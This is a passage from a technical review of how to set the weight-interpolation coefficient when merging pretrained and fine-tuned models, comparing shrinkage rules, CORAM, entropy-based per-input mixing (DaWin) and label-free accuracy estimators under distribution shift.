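| Ratio of the updates' energies | 2.08 / 2.07 / 1.75 | Right order, too small |
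| A spectral statistic | 1.08 / 2.73 / 2.55 | Fits only Llama-3.2-3B |
| Cross terms between the updates | 1.92 / 2.13 / 1.72 | Wrong direction |
| Fisher energy, computed for two cases | 1.87 / 1.81 | Too small |
| Divergence of outputs on calibration data | at most 1.5 | Too small |
| (N + 1)/2 | 3.0 / 3.0 / 2.0 | Too large for five models |
| Correction for curvature | 2.09 / 2.03 / 1.72 | Below the linear estimate |
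| √N | 2.24 / 2.24 / 1.73 | Best common scale |
| Best values in the main sweeps | 2.25–2.40 / 2.60 / 1.60–2.00 | |

The formulas range from 1 to 3, and choosing among them required sweeps on labelled benchmarks, as did setting κ. With κ fixed, the rule came within 0.72 points of the best λ for every configuration in the main results. In a fairer test, κ was estimated without the model being tested, and for Llama-3.2-3B this lost only 0.29 points. The value of 0.5 comes from a single base model, Gemma-2-9B, and nobody has tested it on another. The theory doesn't explain this value, since Sui and colleagues prove that uneven sizes alone leave the factor at √N.

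### With one pretrained and one fine-tuned model

Only the shrinkage formula can be used for a single pair, and it needs a second fine-tuning run to measure θ. The extra run need not double the training compute. Jang and colleagues compared Model Stock using two 8-epoch runs with ordinary fine-tuning using one 16-epoch run, and Model Stock was 0.4 points better on ImageNet and 2.1 points better under shift. Two checkpoints from the same run are a poor substitute because they share much of their noise, so the angle between them is likely to be too small and the resulting α too large.

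NAN is of little use here. Fine-tuning usually changes the total length of the weights only slightly, so the inverse-length rule gives both models about the same share. If the lengths were 100 and 101, α would be 0.498. But the reasoning behind the rule is to weight models by their amount of training data, which would make α about 0.003 for CLIP's 400 million images and ImageNet's 1.28 million. The rule's result near 0.5 therefore doesn't support the 0.5 default.

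CORAM's rule doesn't apply when there is only one fine-tuned model. Nothing cancels, √N is 1, and κ = 1.15 would move the weights past the fine-tuned model instead of back towards the pretrained one.

### Training noise and distribution shift

None of these formulas contains a term for the target distribution, so two developers with the same checkpoints get the same coefficient, even if one expects sketches and the other expects photographs like ImageNet's.

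Jang and colleagues say WiSE-FT outperforms ordinary fine-tuning because the mixture is closer to the centre. Their measurements on ViT-B/32, from runs merged once after training, support this explanation for ImageNet but not for the distribution shifts.

| Model | Distance from the centre | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 13.13 | 79.7 | 46.4 |
| Average of two | 9.19 | 80.2 | 47.8 |
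| Average of three | 7.44 | 80.4 | 48.2 |
| Average of 50 | about 0 | 80.6 | 48.9 |
| Two runs, with the angle rule | 7.62 | 80.3 | 50.4 |
| Three runs, with the angle rule | 6.49 | 80.4 | 50.2 |
| Four runs, with the angle rule | 5.16 | 80.5 | 49.8 |

ImageNet accuracy depends almost entirely on the distance to the centre. Under shift, two runs merged by the angle rule beat the centre by 1.5 points, so noise reduction can't explain the whole gain. The pretrained model also contributes. As the number of runs grows, there is less noise to correct, so the rule mixes in less of the pretrained model and accuracy under shift falls. With unlimited runs, the rule would mix in none of it, and the remaining gain would disappear.

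Jang and colleagues also plotted the error around these models, which shows how noise and shift are related. For each of the five shifts, the lowest error lay on the line between the pretrained model and the centre, but its position on that line varied with the shift, as in the CLIP sweeps.

Their observation suggests a small extension of the derivation. Suppose that the best weights for a target are θ_pre + s·μ, where s is 1 if the target is just like the fine-tuning data and smaller if it calls for more of the pretrained model. Minimising the expected squared distance to that point gives

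α = s·S/(S + V/N).

The weights determine the fraction but not s, which depends on the target. In the 60° example with two runs, α is 0.67 for s = 1 and 0.33 for s = 0.5, and nothing in the checkpoints shows which is right. A developer with several runs can still average them to reduce noise and choose α another way. In the CLIP experiments, interpolating from an average of more runs gave a better trade-off between ImageNet and shifted accuracy.

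CORAM's constants have a similar bias, because Sui and colleagues chose them by performance on the tasks the merged models were trained for. On the vision-language models, the best version of CORAM averaged 64.4 on those tasks, compared with 62.7 for plain averaging. On two outside benchmarks it averaged 68.8, compared with 71.2 for plain averaging and 73.5 for the original model. CORAM averaged lower than plain averaging on outside tasks for three of the four groups of models.

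### Tuned and untuned coefficients

A rule that ignores the target may still do better than tuning on the wrong data. Two earlier results support this: the fixed 0.5 on the CLIP paths and Model Stock in Buades and Lisani's comparison both did better under distribution shift than a choice made on ImageNet validation data. Such a rule is also reproducible, and it only has to come near the best α, because regret grows with the square of a small error in α.

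Tuning the coefficient usually improves results, sometimes by a lot, when the tuning data come from the tasks on which the model will be tested. *To See a World in a Spark of Neuron* (Fang, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracies, in per cent, for task arithmetic with and without a tuned λ. The coefficient λ multiplies the sum of the N weight changes, so λ = 1/N is plain averaging.

| Models merged | λ = 1/N | λ = 1 | Tuned λ |
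|---|---|---|---|
| Seven language tasks, T5-Large | 51.6 | 59.7 | 74.6 |
| Eight image tasks, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.8 | 60.4 | 70.1 |
| Eight image tasks, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 79.6 | 83.3 | 84.5 |

Neither fixed value is reliably better. The merging method also matters. Fang and colleagues' method scored 77.6% on the language tasks with a λ computed from the weights, higher than task arithmetic with a tuned λ. Tuning raised the method's score to 82.2%, partly by also adjusting how many small weight changes it discards.

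*Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (Xia, 2026) removes the coefficient. The method deletes from each model's change the directions in which the other models changed most, then adds up the rest. On eight image tasks with CLIP ViT-B/16, it averaged 89.5%, while task arithmetic reached 75.2% with the best λ from a sweep. On the language model RoBERTa-large, it did worse than task arithmetic. The method still requires choosing how many directions to delete, and Xia chose this number on the same eight image tasks. With only one fine-tuned model, there are no directions to delete, so the method would return that model unaltered.

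Tuning a coefficient takes very little data if the data come from the target distribution. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, found that tuning improved all four merging methods they tested, compared with the better of two fixed values. For task arithmetic on nine image tasks with CLIP ViT-B/32, a search using one labelled example per class gave 62.4% accuracy, the same as a search using the full tuning sets. Those examples came from the same datasets as the test images, and a developer facing an unknown shift has no such examples.

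## Letting unlabelled inputs set the coefficient after release

A coefficient computed from the weights is the same for every target. After release, inputs from the target arrive, usually without labels. A developer who knew nothing about the target beforehand can then measure how confident each model is on these inputs and how often two models disagree. The developer can use these measurements to set a separate α for each input, or to estimate the accuracy of each mixture and keep the one with the highest estimate.

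### A separate coefficient for each input

DaWin, the method that Oh and colleagues developed, sets α anew for every input x:

1. Run the pretrained model and the fine-tuned model on x.
2. Compute the entropy of each model's predicted probabilities, H = −Σ p·ln p, summed over the classes. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when it is spread evenly.
3. Convert the two entropies into a coefficient: α(x) = e^(−H_ft) / (e^(−H_pre) + e^(−H_ft)).
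4. Mix the weights with this α and run the mixture on x.

The model with the lower entropy gets the larger share. Take two invented inputs and three classes:

| Input | Pretrained model's probabilities | H_pre | Fine-tuned model's probabilities | H_ft | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.03 | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Sketch | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.64 | 40%, 35%, 25% | 1.08 | 0.39 |

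Equal entropies give α = 0.5. With C classes, entropy can't exceed ln C, so α always lies between 1/(C + 1) and C/(C + 1). That range covers nearly the whole path for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but only 1/3 to 2/3 for a task with two classes. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, where an even mix lost at least 23.7 points, the formula could never give a mix close to the fine-tuned model.

Building a new network for every input is slow, so DaWin groups similar coefficients. It computes α(x) for a batch of inputs and fits a mixture of K Beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. It then assigns each input the mean of the distribution that best fits its coefficient. If K is 3 and the means are 0.35, 0.5 and 0.66, the photograph gets 0.66 and the sketch gets 0.35, and DaWin builds only three networks for the batch. Fitting takes about 30 seconds for 50,000 inputs. Oh and colleagues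 set K to 3, 5 and 2 for their three CLIP models.

The published results also depend on two additions. The first is temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. Fitting that constant requires labelled in-distribution validation data. The second is an adjustment based on each model's average entropy over the whole test set. This adjustment adds only 0.1 to 0.3 points under shift, and a live product doesn't have all its inputs at once.

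### How much the entropies contribute

Oh and colleagues compared DaWin with a single α chosen on ImageNet validation data. DaWin raised average accuracy on the five shifts from 51.0% to 54.4% for ViT-B/32, from 64.2% to 66.9% for ViT-B/16 and from 73.2% to 76.0% for ViT-L/14. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

However, choosing α on ImageNet data is a weak baseline under distribution shift. It gave α = 0.8 for ViT-B/32. Oh and colleagues also drew coefficients at random, which shows how much accuracy comes from smaller values alone. Accuracies are in per cent.

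| How ViT-B/32 gets its α | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every input | 79.1 | 51.0 |
| Random, centred on 0.8 | 79.1 | 51.1 |
| Random, centred on 0.5 | 77.5 | 54.1 |
| Entropy, without temperature scaling | 76.6 | 54.0 |
| Entropy, with temperature scaling (DaWin) | 78.7 | 54.4 |
| True labels | 83.4 | 60.6 |

Random coefficients around 0.5 gain 3.1 of DaWin's 3.4 points under shift without using the inputs. The comparison doesn't include a fixed 0.5, but it would probably do about as well as the random values, since scattering coefficients around a good value usually lowers accuracy slightly. The entropies mainly help on ImageNet, where DaWin scores 1.2 points above the random values. That gain is still useful, and in the plots of Oh and colleagues, DaWin has a better combination of ImageNet and shifted accuracy than any static α from 0.1 to 0.9.

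The last row comes from a pilot experiment that measured how much per-input coefficients might gain. For an image with the correct class y, the researchers set

α(x) = p_ft(y) / (p_pre(y) + p_ft(y)),

where p(y) is the probability that each model gives to the correct class. The resulting 60.6% is a ceiling for the pilot, not for weight interpolation in general, because a finer search on each image could find better coefficients. It is also out of reach for any rule without labels. The label reveals which model is right about an image, and the image alone often doesn't.

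Per-input weights can also be based on distance to training images instead of confidence. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, collect the training images that the fine-tuned model gets right and the pretrained model gets wrong. The closer a new input is to these images, the more weight the fine-tuned model gets. For ViT-B/16, this method averaged 61.8% accuracy under distribution shift, compared with 60.6% for weight interpolation. It mixes the two models' outputs instead of their weights, so it doesn't produce a coefficient for weight interpolation.

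### Estimating accuracy without labels

The other approach keeps one α for all inputs. The developer collects unlabelled inputs, uses them to estimate the accuracy of each mixture in a sweep over α, and keeps the mixture with the highest estimate.

No estimator of target accuracy can work for every shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that even complete knowledge of the in-distribution data and the target inputs doesn't determine a classifier's accuracy on the target. The same inputs could have different labels, so every method must assume something about how labels relate to inputs after the shift.

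Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets a confidence threshold on in-distribution data and assumes that the share of inputs below it will also match the error rate on target data. Suppose a mixture gets 80% of 1,000 validation images right. ATC sets the threshold so that 200 of those images fall below it, matching the 200 errors. If 350 of 1,000 target inputs fall below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 65%. In a sweep, each mixture would need its own threshold.

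The estimates for a standard image network were off by an average of 0.8 points across natural ImageNet shifts, using entropy as the measure of confidence after temperature scaling. The errors were 7 to 18 points on four datasets where the shifted images showed new subtypes of the familiar classes, such as an unfamiliar breed in the class "dog".

Two models' agreement is the share of inputs on which they predict the same class, so measuring it takes no labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared hundreds of independently trained networks. When in-distribution and shifted accuracy lay close to a line, in-distribution and shifted agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies didn't follow a line, neither did the agreements. Unlabelled inputs are therefore enough to check whether the accuracies follow a line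 and to estimate that line.

The simpler of their two estimators, ALine-S, puts a model's in-distribution accuracy into the fitted line. This doesn't help in choosing α, because if the slope is positive, the line ranks the mixtures exactly as their validation scores do, and the developer would choose the same coefficient as before.

ALine-D can produce a different ranking, because it also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the shifted inputs. Let zᵢ be the unknown probit of model i's shifted accuracy, vᵢ the probit of its in-distribution accuracy, G the agreement between models i and j, and a the slope of the agreement line. Each pair of models gives an equation,

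(zᵢ + zⱼ)/2 = Φ⁻¹(G_shift) + a·[(vᵢ + vⱼ)/2 − Φ⁻¹(G_in)],

and with at least three models, least squares gives an estimate for each one. Baek and colleagues compared its average error with that of ATC, in percentage points:

| Shifted data | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| FMoW | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| iWildCam | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

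### Would the estimates rank mixtures correctly?

Nobody appears to have published a test of either method on interpolated models. There are several reasons to doubt that agreement on the line would work for them.

Mixtures tend not to lie on the line that relates in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out of Line*, studied 33 mixtures of pretrained and fine-tuned CLIP models. In-distribution accuracy predicted shifted accuracy much less well for these mixtures than for standard ImageNet networks.

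Mixtures from one path may also agree with each other too often. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) lightly fine-tuned many models from the same pretrained weights. The accuracy and agreement lines matched reliably only when each run started with a different random last layer. When the runs differed only in the order of the training examples, the models agreed too much on shifted data. For linear classifiers on CLIP features, tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's average relative error was 37% when only the order differed, compared with 15% for random last layers.

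This failure is dangerous because the agreements still lay close to a line, but with the wrong slope. Baek and colleagues recommend checking whether agreement is linear, and that check would not have detected the problem. Neighbouring mixtures on one interpolation path are probably even more alike than these models. In the study, the method was also unreliable across pretrained models without fine-tuning.

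The most encouraging evidence comes from checkpoints that Baek and colleagues saved while training two networks, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Like the mixtures, checkpoints from the same run are closely related. ALine-D estimated their accuracy with an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2 for the ImageNet network. But both networks were trained from scratch. Also, in the CLIP sweep, all the mixtures from α = 0.25 to 0.50 were within half a point of the best average under shift, so an error of 2 to 4 points could change which mixture is chosen unless the error is about the same for every mixture.

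The same condition applies to ATC. If confidence on shifted inputs rises with α faster than accuracy does, ATC will overestimate the accuracy of mixtures near the fine-tuned end, and the selected α will be too large. A developer with a labelled proxy shift can test for this by hiding the labels, choosing α with ATC or ALine-D, and then using the labels to measure the regret.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found a different measure that did predict how accurate their mixtures were under shift, often with an R² of 0.9 or more. They gradually replaced the Fourier amplitudes of one image, which mostly affect contrast and texture, with those of another, and recorded how soon the prediction changed. Models with more stable predictions were more accurate under shift. However, the 33 mixtures came from three CLIP models of different sizes, so model size rather than α may explain much of the fit.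 The measure also uses only in-distribution images, so it would give the same α for every target.

### Confident and wrong

DaWin and ATC both rely on confidence, but a model can be confident in a wrong prediction. In the earlier example, suppose the fine-tuned model had given 95% to a wrong class for the sketch and 2.5% to each of the others. Its entropy would fall to 0.23 and α would rise from 0.39 to 0.60, giving the fine-tuned model more weight even though its prediction is wrong.

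Oh and colleagues prove that DaWin gives at least half the weight to the correct model when only one of the two is correct. But the proof assumes that the correct model has the lower entropy, and that assumption fails here. Their measurements support it only in part. Across most test sets, the two models' relative entropy tracked their relative loss on the true labels, but the relation was weak on ImageNet-A and did not hold on images that both models got wrong.

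Fine-tuning makes this kind of error more likely. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning CLIP raised accuracy but worsened calibration on all its test sets. Pretrained CLIP wasn't always better calibrated than other kinds of model, so its confidence can't be assumed reliable either. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) found that late in fine-tuning, models' confidence changed more than their accuracy improved. It also found cases of underconfidence, in which DaWin would give the fine-tuned model too little weight.

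Temperature scaling is only a partial remedy, because a temperature fitted on in-distribution data may be wrong for shifted data. Without it, though, DaWin lost 2.1 points on ImageNet and 0.4 under distribution shift, and did slightly worse than the random coefficients around 0.5 on both.

Two other studies suggest ways to improve the confidence scores themselves. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2023) trains for calibration directly, and reduced average calibration error on the five shifts by 0.012 (on a scale from 0 to 1) compared with the best earlier method. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) studies CLIP models that adapt to unlabelled inputs during use. Moving their average entropy back towards the pretrained model's level gave the lowest calibration error on four ImageNet shifts for each adaptation method tested. A similar correction in DaWin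 would bring the two models' average entropies closer together and α closer to 0.5. This might prevent large mistakes, but it would also remove some of the information DaWin uses.

### Running costs and testing

DaWin runs the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model and their mixture on each input. For ViT-B/32, this tripled the computation per image and raised peak memory from 454 to 1,338 megabytes. Total running time on the test sets rose less, from 1,040 to 1,802 seconds, but the first figure, for static interpolation, seems to include the search for α, which a developer does only once. Over a long period of use, DaWin's running time is likely to be closer to three times that of static interpolation.

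A developer who can keep two models in memory can use versions that need less computation. Oh and colleagues tried using the prediction of whichever model had the lower entropy, and averaging the two models' outputs with α(x) as the weight. Both methods need only two networks per input. Across the three CLIP models, they scored 0.9 to 2.0 points below DaWin under shift.

Grouping also makes a prediction depend on the rest of its batch. The same photograph might get α = 0.66 in one batch and 0.60 in another, which could change a borderline prediction and make a reported error harder to reproduce. Batch size hardly affected average accuracy under shift, which stayed between 54.2% and 54.3% for batches of 32 to 2,048 images. But Oh and colleagues evaluated each test set separately, whereas real users may send sketches and photographs together.

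Testing before release is harder too, because there is no longer one fixed set of weights to test. A validation sweep can at least show whether the mixture collapses at any α the rule might choose. A developer could also prepare a few mixtures in advance, such as at α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, test each one, and send every input to the mixture nearest its α(x). The output for an input would then no longer depend on the rest of its batch, although Oh and colleagues didn't test this approach.

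Some products need a fixed model, for example because a regulator has to approve it. The developer can release a mixture at a provisional α, collect inputs for a few weeks, use them to choose a new α, and test the result as a new version. If the developer can label a few hundred of those inputs by hand, they can measure each mixture's accuracy directly instead of inferring it from confidence.
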